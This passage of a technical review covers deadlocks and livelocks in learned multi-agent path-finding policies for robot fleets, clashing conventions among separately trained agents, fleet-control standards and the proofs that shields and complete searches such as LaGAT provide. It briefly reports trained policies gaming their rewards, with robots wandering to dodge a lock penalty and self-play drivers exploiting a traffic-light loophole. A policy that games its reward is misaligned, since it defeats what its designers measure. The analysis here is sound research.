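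As He and colleagues point out, the calculation does not prove that robots fail independently. A deadlock always involves at least two robots waiting for each other. But the same mathematics works if jams, rather than robots, are the independent events. If a run has m separate jams on average, the chance S of a run without any is e⁻ᵐ, so m = −ln(S). With 10,000 robots, m is 1.4 for HMAGAT and 0.05 for PRIMAL3. An operator who sent someone to clear each jam could expect about seven call-outs every five runs with HMAGAT and one every twenty runs with PRIMAL3. If each jam strands several robots, the risk to any one robot is several times the figure in the table.

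PRIMAL3 also succeeded in one run with 50,000 robots and one with 100,000. The larger run would have had about a 60% chance of success at the failure risk measured with 10,000 robots, so its success is only weak evidence that the policy remains as reliable at that size.

Requiring every robot to arrive is the right test when one missing robot spoils the result. An assembly line may be unable to start until the last part arrives, and a robot stuck in a one-lane aisle can block it for all the others. This test also reveals starvation, which an average would hide. In a warehouse with a steady stream of orders, one stuck robot in 10,000 reduces capacity by only 0.01% as long as it blocks no others, so throughput and jams per hour are more useful measures.

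### Attempts to train locking away

Since so many failures come from a few locked robots, an obvious remedy is to train the policy not to lock. In a master's thesis at Delft, *Mitigating dead- and live-locks in Machine Learning-based Multi-Agent Path Finding*, de Klerk (2025) tested three ways to do this and one remedy that acts only while the robots are driving. The starting point was DCC, a policy trained by reinforcement learning in which each robot chooses which others to communicate with.

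- *Lock punishment* takes away extra points for every step a robot spends in a deadlock or livelock.
- *Targeted training* saves the situations in which robots lock and regularly replays them during training.
- *Targeted fine-tuning* gives a finished policy additional training on such situations.
- *Phantom obstacles* involve no training. When a robot locks, the system adds an obstacle to that robot's observations for a few steps, for instance in the cell it keeps returning to. The obstacle isn't real, so the robot can still drive through it.

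The benchmark had 1,440 cases with 4 to 256 robots, half of them on maps without obstacles.

| Method | Success rate | Locks per step |
|---|---|---|
| DCC without changes | 91.0% | 0.312 |
| Lock punishment | 82.4% | 0.137 |
| Targeted training | 88.5% | 0.914 |
| Targeted fine-tuning | 84.9% | 0.419 |
| Phantom obstacles | 92.6% | 0.234 |

All three training methods lowered the success rate. Lock punishment more than halved the number of locks, but the robots took longer paths and finished fewer cases. De Klerk suspects that they avoided the punishment by wandering aimlessly. This could work because a robot counts as livelocked only if it repeats the same pattern three times, which a robot that wanders irregularly never does.

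Fine-tuning may have made the policy forget some of its earlier training, because the new examples involved up to 32 robots and the original training no more than 16. Combining targeted training with fine-tuning reduced the success rate to 50.0%. Phantom obstacles were the only method that helped on its own, but using them solved only about 23 more of the 1,440 cases. In larger maps, locks clustered at gaps in long walls and in enclosed corridors, which funnel robots together.

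Phan, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based curricula for multi-agent path finding via reinforcement learning*, change the order in which robots meet difficult problems. Their robots earn rewards only for reaching goals, and a robot that moves at random would rarely reach a distant one. Training therefore starts with each goal close to the robot's starting place. The maximum distance R increases by one when

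μ − ησ ≥ U,

where μ is the average share of robots that reach their goals, σ measures the uncertainty of that average, η sets how much confidence is required, and U is the pass mark. Subtracting ησ keeps a few lucky runs from making the task harder too soon. An extended version, C3LARA, chooses goals so that robots on crowded floors get more practice in resolving conflicts.

Phan and colleagues report better results than other policies trained by reinforcement learning, using a network less than 5% the size. However, the pass mark, U, applies to the average share of robots that arrive. Unless U is very close to 1, training can move on while a few robots still get stuck, and those few lower the success rate in large fleets.

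*PC2P* (Li, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) uses a planner for the hardest deadlocks. The system treats a robot as stuck if its last four positions show it standing still or going back and forth between two cells. If all the robot's neighbours are also stuck or already at their goals, the system cuts out a small map around the group and uses ODrM* to plan a way out. The learned policy then takes over again. Wang and colleagues' hybrid system similarly uses a local planner to clear jams.

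Using the planner to break up deadlocks raised the success rate from 67% to 77% with 256 robots on an 80-by-80 map, and from 42% to 56% with 512 robots on a 120-by-120 map. Li and colleagues also showed each robot which moves lead to less crowded cells. Without this information, success fell to 50% on the smaller map and 18% on the larger one. Avoiding crowds thus seems to have helped more than breaking up deadlocks, although the planner was still useful for the cases that remained.

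### Do learned policies beat planners?

In large open worlds, PRIMAL outperformed central planners that search for optimal or near-optimal solutions. This seemed to favor learning, but PIBT and LaCAM, which came later, do not require a near-optimal first solution and can handle far larger fleets.

In De Klerk's 2025 tests, ODrM*, the planner that PRIMAL had imitated, solved 97.8% of the benchmark and beat DCC and every modified version of it on success rate, path length and computing time. ODrM* needed 0.032 seconds per robot, compared with 0.191 for the fastest learned version. However, DCC ran on a single processor, and sharing the work among the robots' own computers would probably narrow that gap.

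The policies of 2026 are much closer to the planners in performance. On random maps, PRIMAL3 nearly matched LaCAM3 and LNS2. LNS2, a central planner that starts with colliding paths and repairs them a few robots at a time, solved every random case. In mazes, both planners still worked well with fleets that were too large for the learned policies. He and colleagues conclude that the planners remain stronger under this test, in which they had up to 30 seconds for each case.

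LaCAM3 had up to 30 seconds to plan, which may be too long for a working fleet to stand still whenever something changes, but it solved most of HMAGAT's simpler training problems within one second. Learned policies also need a lot of computing in total. In the small crowded warehouse with 128 robots, HMAGAT took 19 seconds per case on average. It spread this computing over the whole journey, at roughly 0.06 seconds per step, so its robots could start moving almost at once.

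PRIMAL3's results with 10,000 robots are also inconclusive, because He and colleagues compared it only with HMAGAT at that size. Learned and conventional planners also increasingly overlap. HMAGAT and PRIMAL3 both learned from LaCAM3 and use PIBT to choose their final moves, while LaGAT puts a neural network inside LaCAM's search.

These comparisons also leave out late robots and suddenly blocked aisles, the situations in which learned policies should have their greatest advantage. In the one-shot tests, every robot moved exactly on time and the map never changed, conditions that best suit a central plan.

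## Robots trained separately and conventions that clash

In nearly all tests of learned path-finding policies, every robot ran the same network and had trained with copies of it. Robots from rival makers have not trained together, but they already meet in traffic, as when a Cybercab robotaxi got caught between two Waymos. A warehouse that buys from two makers would also have such robots sharing its aisles.

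### Learning while the others learn

When robots train their own networks side by side, which researchers call *independent learning*, each robot's surroundings change as the others learn. Suppose robot 1 makes move a₁ in situation s while robot 2 picks move a₂ with probability π₂(a₂ | s). Robot 1 then ends up in situation s′ with probability

P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

where the sum runs over robot 2's possible moves and T gives the result of each pair of moves. T stays fixed because the floor and the motors don't change. But every update to robot 2's network changes π₂, and therefore P. The classic proofs that a single learner converges to the best policy assume a fixed P, so they don't cover robots that learn side by side. Researchers call this problem *non-stationarity*.

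Suppose two robots meet in an aisle two cells wide. One keeps to its left and the other to its right, which puts them in the same lane, so they block each other. If each learns from this that the other side would have worked, and both switch completely after every failed meeting, they will keep blocking each other and never settle on a convention.

Independent learning often works well in practice. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common training method that limits how far one update can change a policy. The benchmark, introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), uses battles from a video game. A separate agent controls each unit and acts only on that unit's own observations.

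Independent PPO matched or beat the leading joint methods with little tuning. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that it can cope with some forms of non-stationarity. Small updates may be part of the reason, since robots in the aisle settle on a side if they shift their preferences gradually. However, each unit fought alongside teammates from its own training run, so the result is little evidence of how units from different runs would perform together.

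### The passing game

The same aisle shows how two good fleets can fail together. A meeting scores 1 if the robots pass and 0 if they block each other:

| | Robot 2 keeps left | Robot 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Robot 1 keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Suppose engineers train one shared policy that keeps left with probability p. Two copies of it pass each other with probability

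p² + (1 − p)².

This is lowest at p = ½ and rises in both directions, so training pushes p towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. A network whose random starting weights give p = 0.51 ends up always keeping left, and one that starts at 0.49 ends up always keeping right. Both fleets score a perfect 1 in their own tests, so you can't tell from the score which side a fleet keeps to.

If fleet A keeps left and fleet B keeps right, two robots meeting head-on move to the same side of the passage and block each other, so every meeting between the fleets scores 0. If each policy always repeats its choice, trying again doesn't help and the robots are deadlocked. Their conflicting conventions cause this deadlock, whereas identical robots can block each other at a doorway because they make the same choice.

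Two fleets that each settled at random on a side to pass on have a 1/2 chance of clashing. Their expected joint score is ½, although any given pair either always passes or always clashes. If each maker's fleet settles on a side this way, the chance that they all agree is 1/4 with three makers and 1/16 with five.

A few newcomers can cause frequent clashes. If 10 robots that keep right join 90 that keep left, and robots meet at random, about 18% of all meetings are clashes (2 · 0.1 · 0.9). Each newcomer clashes in about 90% of its meetings.

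### Cross-play in card games

Researchers look for such clashes by training several policies with the same method, each from a different random starting point, and pairing them. The *self-play* score is the average score when each policy plays with itself, and the *cross-play* score is the average over mixed pairs. In the passing game, these would be 1 and about ½.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without any practice together. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods and had every pair play 10,000 games.

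| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD (standard method) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost the same, so an engineer who tested each agent only with itself could not predict the differences in cross-play. The SAD agents had developed private codes. One agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as a request to play the second card.

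Other-Play discourages such codes by renaming the card colours at random, separately for each player, before every training game. A code that depends on a particular colour then fails during training. Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two players score only if they pick the same one of ten levers. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained players match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play settles on the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that both players can tell apart from the rest.

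The passing game has no such odd lever. If training swaps left and right for one of the robots half of the time, the expected score is

½[p² + (1 − p)²] + ½[2p(1 − p)] = ½

for every p, so training has nothing to improve. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) identifies the same gap in a game where two players must pick the same card. Its remedy is to train agents to read each other's attention and converge on one card. In an aisle, an early swerve could serve as a similar signal.

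Coordination gets harder as more separately trained agents are mixed. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored an average of 23.98 with copies of themselves but 17.36 when all three came from different training runs. Groups of three different agents also had more trouble than groups that included two copies of the same agent.

If several makers agreed to use Other-Play, each would still write its own code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 22 versions that differed in programming details, training each version eight times. They dropped the 11 versions that did poorly even in self-play. In the cooperative game Yokai, the remaining agents scored an average of 4.85 with partners from other versions and 4.89 with partners from their own. Differences in code did no measurable harm in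 this game, but all the partners had used the same training method.

Makers could also publish the convention itself. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), AI coding agents wrote programs that play Hanabi. A program by the AI model Fable scored 14.87 with an unfamiliar bot that follows conventions popular among human players. When Fable had a written description of those conventions, the score rose to 20.25, closing 87% of the gap to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself.

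### Mixed traffic in driving simulators

Driving is more like warehouse work than card games are, and two direct tests of mixed traffic found no clash. *Nocturne* (2022) paired policies from five training runs, so that one run controlled half the cars in each scene and another run controlled the rest. The cars showed no sign of incompatible conventions over 100 scenes. But they often failed in scenes that required interaction, and clashes could appear as the policies improve, according to the paper.

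*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) also mixed policies from five separate training runs, and they did as well together as alone. This was an easy test, because training kept all five close to the same policy, which imitated human drivers, and the map showed the direction of traffic. Both would lead every policy to drive on the same side of the road.

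The same study shows that a policy can keep following a convention where it no longer applies. In simulated Singapore, where traffic keeps left, two cars controlled by a policy trained on Boston data drifted to their right and crashed head-on. Further training on Singapore's map raised the success rate from 42% to over 90%.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested self-play driving policies among familiar and unfamiliar drivers in 1,000 difficult scenes, scoring them from 0 to 100. The policies averaged 59 among cars trained in the same way, 45 among cars following a simple rule-based model, 40 among cautious learned drivers and 37 among replayed human drivers. They conclude that the policies had overfitted to their training partners. That probably explains only part of the drop, because the score of a rule-based planner, which had no training partners,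 also fell from 29 to 8 among cautious drivers and to 21 among replayed humans.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found that a self-play policy collided in 1.0% of cases among copies of itself and 2.7% among replayed human drivers, where it was at fault in 2.1% of cases. They then trained a policy with a penalty for departing from a model of human driving built from 30 minutes of data, which cut at-fault collisions to 0.7%. Replayed cars always follow their recorded tracks, so tests with replayed cars can measure collisions but can't detect deadlocks in which two cars each wait for the other to go.

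Standoffs are common even among robots running copies of the same controller. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *CounterPlay* that most failures of a well-trained self-play driver are timeouts in which it keeps yielding or stays deadlocked. Their method returns to an earlier moment and gives the failed car a different driving style, anywhere from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars keep theirs. It accepts a retry only if the car arrives safely and no other car crashes or leaves the road when it otherwise would not have, or does so earlier than it would have. Training on the accepted retries resolved a substantial share of the timeouts. Changing one car's behaviour was enough in those cases, which suggests that a mixed fleet could sometimes avoid standoffs that trap identical robots.

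The clearest example of clashing conventions is a case study by Hammond and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They fine-tuned one language model on the American rule for emergency vehicles, which is to pull over to the right, and another on the Indian rule, which is to pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while the original models failed in 2 of 40.

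The result is a valid demonstration of the passing game, but the training data built in the opposite conventions, so the result doesn't show how often separately trained vehicles would develop them by themselves. The models were also versions of GPT-3.5 that chose actions from written descriptions of the scene, which is very different from how a robot's controller works.

### Published rules of the road

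If every maker adopts the rule "keep right", robots can pass each other without communicating. Aviation is developing similar rules for shared airspace. NASA is studying practices for handling conflicts between operators and using the airspace fairly. The industry defines these practices and the US aviation regulator approves them.

A rule settles right of way only in the situations it covers. "Keep right" doesn't determine which of two robots should back out of a corridor one cell wide. A learned policy also won't follow a rule just because someone has published it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) found that self-play drivers had no incentive to stop at stop signs and exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic lights. A robot's maker has to build the rule into the reward, the training examples or the shield.

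### VDA 5050: a common language for one fleet control

VDA 5050, a voluntary standard from two German industry associations, defines messages between robots and a central fleet control so that one system can direct robots from several makers. The current version, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), explicitly excludes methods for routing, prioritization, congestion handling and deadlock resolution. The fleet control must detect and resolve deadlocks, but its builder chooses the method.

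This version also introduces zones for robots that plan their own paths. Several types affect right of way:

- A *directed* zone sets a direction of travel, with a strict setting that allows almost no deviation. Two such zones side by side make a two-lane aisle and settle the passing game.
- A robot may enter a *release* zone only after the fleet control grants its request. If the zone covers a one-lane corridor and the fleet control admits only one direction at a time, robots can't meet head-on there.
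- In a *coordinated replanning* zone, a robot needs approval for its planned path and for any later change to it.

The standard doesn't determine which robot should get permission first. It also doesn't prevent the fleet control from admitting two robots to neighbouring release zones when each needs to enter the other's zone next. If each zone holds only one robot, this creates a circular wait. If a robot's permission expires while it is inside a zone, it stops by default, which could block a narrow corridor. Some robots can't process zones, so each robot has to report which types it supports.

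### Open-RMF: negotiation between fleets

Open-RMF is open-source software for sites where each maker keeps its own fleet manager. OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* describes how it handles traffic:

1. Each fleet reports the routes and times it expects for its robots to a shared schedule.
2. When the schedule detects a future conflict, it notifies the fleets involved.
3. Each fleet submits its preferred routes, and the others respond with routes that accommodate them.
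4. A judge, meaning a program installed by the company that sets up the site, picks one combination.

In *Do all fleet adapters share the same graph?*, a developer explains that the fleets don't need a common map of lanes because the system compares predicted trajectories.

Negotiation settles right of way case by case. According to OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the default judge minimizes the total delay and gives no robot priority, though a site can install a different judge. Minimizing total delay could still lead to starvation if a lone robot repeatedly had to wait for a long column of others. OSRF also acknowledges that repeated failures to agree can end in a real deadlock, but expects a new negotiation to succeed once the robots are standing still.

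A user complained in February 2025 that robots keep moving after a failed negotiation, in the forum thread *Robots Continue Moving with Conflict Plan After Negotiation Forfeit, Creating Safety Concerns*. The developer mxgrey replied that the designers had expected the robots' own navigation to resolve such conflicts. In practice, this works only where robots have plenty of room, and negotiations are hardest when robots are already face to face.

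The developers were therefore rewriting the system so that a robot can change its plan only with the consent of all the others. Until then, they advised operators to mark trouble spots as "mutex groups", which robots go through one at a time without negotiating.

Negotiation also depends on how much control each maker gives up. In each shared space, Open-RMF allows at most one fleet that reports its movements but takes no commands, because with two or more, avoiding deadlock becomes nearly impossible. *Traffic Management Interfaces for the Next Generation*, a proposal for the redesigned system, warns that deadlock may be unavoidable whenever traffic information flows only one way. A learned policy that picks only its next move has no route to report, so its maker would have to predict one, for example by simulating the policy's future moves.

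### Missing tests in narrow aisles

None of these experiments put separately trained robots in a narrow aisle. Hanabi players can't physically block each other, and simulated cars usually have lanes that keep opposing traffic apart. The closest robotics studies don't show how such robots would behave there either. *LEARN* (2025), which trains flying robots to navigate with an onboard policy, lists unpredictable third-party robots among the things that may make its policy fail. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025) has robots share a narrow corridor without communicating, but leaves the effect of differences in their decision-making to future experiments.

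Researchers could first test in simulation whether separately trained policies clash. They could run PRIMAL3 on half the robots in a maze and HMAGAT on the other half, use a single PIBT shield for all of them, and compare the success rate with that of each policy alone.

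## Which guarantees survive when the policy is learned

The guarantees that can be proved for a fleet with learned policies depend on the mechanisms engineers add around the neural network. A single PIBT shield would keep robots from two manufacturers from colliding, whatever moves their policies output, but it would not guarantee that the robots reach their destinations. The strongest proofs require information about every robot.

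### A bare policy and the simplest shield

A learned policy does not by itself guarantee safety or progress. *Work Smarter Not Harder* (2024) makes this point about networks trained to pick each robot's next move. Even rare mistakes matter in a large fleet. About 99.5% of PRIMAL2's moves were valid at the end of training. At that rate, the chance that 128 robots all make valid moves in the same step is 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%.

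The simplest shield makes robots wait if their moves would collide. A waiting robot may block the one behind it, so the shield checks again and stops more robots until no collisions remain. Only the robots involved need to communicate. But if they keep proposing the same moves, the shield keeps stopping them, and they are deadlocked.

### CS-PIBT

*Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (Veerapaneni et al., 2024) proposes a better shield, CS-PIBT (collision shield PIBT). It converts the network's probabilities for all five of a robot's moves into a ranking, which PIBT uses in place of its usual ranking by distance. A robot that loses a contested cell then tries its next choice instead of freezing.

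Veerapaneni's 2026 thesis develops this work and reports tests with two networks on a 32-by-32 map with a tenth of its cells blocked. One was MAGAT, in which nearby robots exchange messages, and the other was a much smaller network without messages. Each success rate comes from 25 scenarios with five random seeds.

| Robots | MAGAT, simple shield | MAGAT, CS-PIBT | Small network, CS-PIBT | PIBT alone |
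|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% | 88% | 98% |
| 200 | 0% | 59% | 59% | 83% |
| 300 | not reported | 0% | 0% | 55% |

With the simple shield, the small network could handle only about ten robots. CS-PIBT raised this to 200 without retraining, and took 0.05 milliseconds per step for a fleet of that size. But with 200 or more robots, PIBT alone did better than either network, so much of the improvement probably came from PIBT rather than from what the networks had learned.

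A follow-up experiment supports this. Veerapaneni and his co-authors collected over 700,000 training examples, each showing a whole fleet at one moment, but the resulting policy performed poorly with the simple shield. With CS-PIBT, a policy trained on a hundredth of the data in less than five minutes outperformed EPH, a leading policy trained by reinforcement learning. Veerapaneni recommends that researchers always compare a shielded policy with PIBT alone.

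*Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) still uses CS-PIBT for its policies. Because PIBT can always fall back on making every robot wait, CS-PIBT guarantees that no step causes a collision, but it does not guarantee progress.

### Shields during training and learned barrier functions

Other shields also come with a proof of safety but not of progress. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, 2021) uses shields to protect robots during and after training. An algorithm takes a model of the surroundings and a formal safety rule, and computes which joint moves could lead to a violation. The shield then corrects those moves. One version checks the moves of all robots together, while another divides the work among several shields, each responsible for some of the robots. If the model is right, the safety proof holds however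 the networks change during training.

A learned barrier function usually offers weaker evidence. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021), Qin and colleagues train a policy together with a second network that serves as its barrier function, h, and should meet the same conditions as a hand-written barrier. If these conditions held in every state, they would prove that robots starting in safe states never collide. But training can test them only in the states it samples.

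If engineers check N randomly drawn states and find no violation, they can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/N, because a higher rate would have produced at least one violation with more than 95% probability. For 10,000 states, the limit is 0.03%. A hundred robots that each make one decision per second make 360,000 decisions an hour, so this rate would allow up to 108 violations an hour, though not every violation has to end in a collision. The result is a *statistical certificate*, not a proof, and it applies only if the robots meet the same mix of states in use as in the sample. A jam may well change that mix.

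Engineers can prove a barrier with software that bounds the network's output over every state in a region, though this quickly gets harder as the number of robots grows. Even a proven barrier would rule out only collisions. The hand-written barrier functions that Grover and colleagues analysed keep robots apart but still lead them into deadlock.

### What randomness can guarantee

CS-PIBT can sort a robot's moves from most to least probable, or it can draw the ranking at random, with likelier moves tending to come first. If "up" has a probability of 55% and "down" 45%, sorting always puts "up" first, while a random draw does so 55% of the time. Veerapaneni found that drawing at random worked much better. With sorted rankings, pairs of robots often moved back and forth between the same few positions.

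Random moves can even give a progress guarantee. Suppose the policy gives each of a robot's five moves a probability of at least ε in every situation, and the robots draw their moves independently. On a two-way floor with reversible moves, a solvable instance stays solvable from every configuration the fleet reaches. Let L be the most steps that a shortest solution takes from any of these configurations. With n robots, the chance that they follow such a solution exactly over the next L steps is at least

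q = εⁿᴸ.

If they don't, they are in another solvable configuration and have at least the same chance again. After k attempts, the chance that the fleet has never had all its robots at their goals is at most (1 − q)ᵏ. This falls towards zero as k grows, so the fleet is certain to get there eventually. The argument still holds with CS-PIBT, because robots whose first choices are compatible all get them.

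The wait may be extremely long. Take ε = 0.025 and a jam of four robots that can escape only if each makes one particular move in the same step. If the policy gives each of those moves the minimum probability, the chance of escape is

0.025⁴ = 1 / 2,560,000

per step. The robots need about 2.6 million tries on average, or 30 days at one try per second. If they need two such steps in a row, the average is over 200,000 years. If each of the four moves had a probability of one half, a single step would take 16 tries on average. In practice, it matters far more whether the policy favours the right moves than whether it rules any out.

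The figure of 0.025 comes from PRIMAL3, in which He and colleagues train the network to give the planner's move a probability of 0.9 and each of the other four moves 0.025. These are only targets, and the trained network can give a move a probability below 0.025. Engineers could enforce 0.025 as a minimum by replacing each probability p with 0.025 + 0.875p, but then even a robot that was completely sure of its best move would choose another one in a tenth of its steps.

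The argument requires reversible moves, so it doesn't cover the warehouse vehicles of Nagai and Okumura. Those vehicles can reach configurations with no way out, and randomness can't free them.

### Why PIBT's progress theorem fails

PIBT's own guarantee is deterministic. The proof by Okumura and colleagues, which covers floors with suitable loops, requires the top-priority robot to get closer to its goal at every step. Under CS-PIBT that robot still gets its first choice, but the network makes that choice and may pick a cell that is no closer to the goal.

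For example, suppose two robots share a floor with two rows of three cells. Robot 1 has to get from the left end of the top row to the right end, and Robot 2 has to do the same in the bottom row. Both run the same deterministic policy, which ranks moving right first in the left column and moving left first in the middle column.

In the first step both robots move to the middle, and in the second they both move back. They repeat these two steps forever, and neither arrives. The shield does not intervene because the robots never come into conflict. The floor satisfies the theorem's condition on loops, and both robots would arrive in two steps with the usual ranking by distance.

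Priorities that persist over time help against starvation, but they don't stop a robot from moving back and forth without making progress. Such a robot gains priority with every step and never gives it up. It can then keep pushing other robots aside without getting anywhere, and no other robot ever gets the highest priority. Veerapaneni's tests of CS-PIBT already used persistent priorities, and neither network solved any case with 300 robots.

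PRIMAL3's priorities leave a second gap in the proof. Each robot's priority is the sum of its travel time, a score from the network and its distance to the goal. In a one-shot problem, all robots that have yet to arrive have the same travel time, so the other two terms determine their priority order. Those two terms can change at every step, so a robot may lose the highest priority before it arrives.

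### Restoring the proof

The simplest way to restore the theorem is to rank moves by distance first and use the network only to break ties. On an open grid, a robot whose goal lies to the north-east can get closer by going either north or east, and the network picks between them. The top-priority robot's first choice is then always a cell closer to its goal, so the proof holds under PIBT's own rule for priorities and the same condition on loops.

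Veerapaneni tested this kind of ranking with MAGAT to improve performance rather than restore the theorem. With 100 robots, the average path shortened from 27.2 to 25.0 steps. The success rate fell from 97% to 92% with 100 robots and from 59% to 41% with 200, but rose from 0% to 28% with 300. These failures don't contradict the theorem, because the tests required all robots to be at their goals at the same time.

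The proof actually requires less than this. It depends on how the top-priority robot ranks its moves, but the other robots can rank theirs in any order as long as they try every move before giving up. A robot could therefore follow its learned policy for the first K steps of a journey and switch to ranking by distance if it still hasn't arrived. After K steps, the top-priority robot is always one that has switched, so by the argument of Okumura and colleagues every robot reaches its goal at least once within

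K + diam(G) · n

steps. Each robot needs only a clock, a distance map and the messages that PIBT already uses. A large K gives the policy more freedom, but any jam it causes may also last longer. This rule follows from the proof and is not a tested design.

The distances must be accurate. In another experiment, Veerapaneni multiplied each distance by a random factor between 0.9 and 1, and PIBT failed completely. Neighbouring cells differ by only one or two steps in their distance from the goal, so at 30 steps a 10% error can make a farther cell look closer. MAGAT did not use these distances, so the errors didn't affect it. Learned policies may therefore be most useful where robots can't compute exact distances, for instance on a partly unknown floor, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply there.

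### Detecting repeated states

The system can also let the policy choose freely and override it when the robots start to repeat earlier configurations. To detect every livelock, a program has to store all the configurations so far and compare all the robots' current positions with them.

Robots can look for simpler signs on their own, such as returning to the same cell with the same neighbours. This needs only a short memory, but a check that looks back three steps will miss a ten-step loop. If the fallback is to back out of a jam and then return to the same policy, the robots may drive straight back into it, making the fallback part of a longer loop.

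Detection with a temporary fallback therefore doesn't guarantee progress, although it can help in practice, as it did with phantom obstacles and PC2P. A time limit like K is easier to use in a proof, because a robot that never arrives always exceeds the limit, whether it stands still, goes round a long loop or wanders at random.

### Putting the policy inside a complete search

LaCAM offers a stronger guarantee because its completeness doesn't depend on how good the proposed moves are. If CS-PIBT replaces PIBT inside LaCAM, the search still finds a solution whenever one exists, even if the network's moves are bad.

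In Veerapaneni's tests, adding the search raised the small network's success rate from 59% to 99% with 200 robots and from 0% to 89% with 300. MAGAT's rose from 59% to 87% with 200 robots but stayed at 0% with 300. The search is complete with either network, but completeness does not limit how long a search takes, and the tests stopped after 60 seconds. Ordinary LaCAM, which ranks moves by distance, solved every case, including those with 400 robots. Veerapaneni concluded that the learned methods needed more work to build and performed worse.

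#### LaGAT

In October 2025, Jain and colleagues presented a counterexample on crowded maps: LaGAT, a planner that puts an improved version of MAGAT inside LaCAM. Training the network on LaCAM3's solutions to 21,000 problems took about 100 hours on one graphics processor. It then trained for another four to eight hours on 1,000 problems from the map where it would be used. This extra training is practical for warehouses because their layouts rarely change.

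Jain and colleagues always use the network's moves in order of probability. Drawing them at random would avoid some loops, but it would also lead to worse paths. LaGAT instead checks for loops whenever the search produces a new configuration, which it compares with those from a few steps earlier. It counts a robot as stuck if three things are true:

- The robot is not at its goal.
- It is in the same cell as in the earlier configuration.
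- The same robots occupy the same neighbouring cells.

The search then returns to the earlier configuration and marks the robot as "unguided" there. From that configuration, PIBT ranks the robot's moves by distance instead of using the network's output. The search also discards the constraints it has built up there and starts again.

Jain and colleagues prove that LaGAT is complete even though it discards constraints. LaCAM's completeness proof requires the search to work through all the constraints at each configuration, and a search that kept restarting might never finish. In LaGAT, a robot marked as unguided at a configuration stays unguided there for the rest of the search, and each restart marks at least one more robot, so with n robots there can be at most n restarts per configuration. After the last restart, the search works through all the constraints as usual.

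The comparison of LaGAT with LaCAM3 used 32 problems for each map and number of robots. Both planners had 30 seconds and used the same method to improve their first solutions. On crowded warehouse, maze and room maps, LaGAT took longer to find a first solution, but the robots' total travel time was lower both in that solution and at the deadline. On a crowded map with random obstacles, LaGAT solved 30 of the 32 problems at the highest density, and LaCAM3 solved 24. With only 32 problems, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

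LaGAT had little advantage on large, open maps. LaCAM3's first solutions were already close to optimal, and LaGAT's were slightly worse. By the deadline the two were about equal, with LaGAT often slightly ahead. Jain and colleagues recommend LaGAT for small, crowded maps of around 20 by 20 cells with many obstacles. On much larger maps, each robot's limited view can lead to poor routes, and when there are few robots, LaCAM3's solutions leave little to improve.

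LaGAT was also tested on the most crowded problems with parts removed one at a time. Both the general training and the map-specific training were important for solving the problems at all. The network's guidance and the search, especially the check for loops, reduced travel time the most. The loop check improves the paths, but the planner would be guaranteed complete without it.

#### Searching while the fleet moves

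LaGAT plans the whole journey before the robots set off. *Real-Time LaCAM* (Liang, Veerapaneni and colleagues, 2025) spreads the search over the journey instead. The planner searches for a few milliseconds, the fleet moves one step, and the search resumes where it stopped. The planner stores every configuration it has explored and the joint moves it has tried from each. If the search moves to another branch, the robots may have to drive back through earlier configurations to reach it.

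The method explores the same configurations as ordinary LaCAM, so it is also complete. In tests it had the same success rate as LaCAM, even with a hundredth of a millisecond to search before each step. A version that discarded its search after each step did very badly on the harder maps with short time limits. This shows that the guarantee depends on keeping the search between steps and doesn't require planning the whole journey in advance.

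The robots' paths were worse, however. With the shortest limits, solution costs on two of the maps were 10 to 100 times higher, because the fleet set off before the search had found a good direction. Liang and colleagues also ran the method with a learned policy, and this combination did better than the same policy with CS-PIBT. The proof relies on reversible moves, so it doesn't cover vehicles that can't return the way they came.

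An earlier framework, WinC-MAPF, also uses memory. It penalizes configurations the robots have already visited, so that they eventually try others. But its original version needs the best possible plan for each short stretch, and according to Liang and colleagues it can take several seconds to plan a single step.

### What completeness costs

The table compares the arrangements. All of them can still leave a fleet congested.

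| Arrangement | What is proved | What can still go wrong | Information needed while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare policy | Nothing | Collisions and every kind of jam | The robot's own observations and any messages the policy uses |
| CS-PIBT | No collisions | Deadlock, livelock, starvation | Also messages between robots in each other's way |
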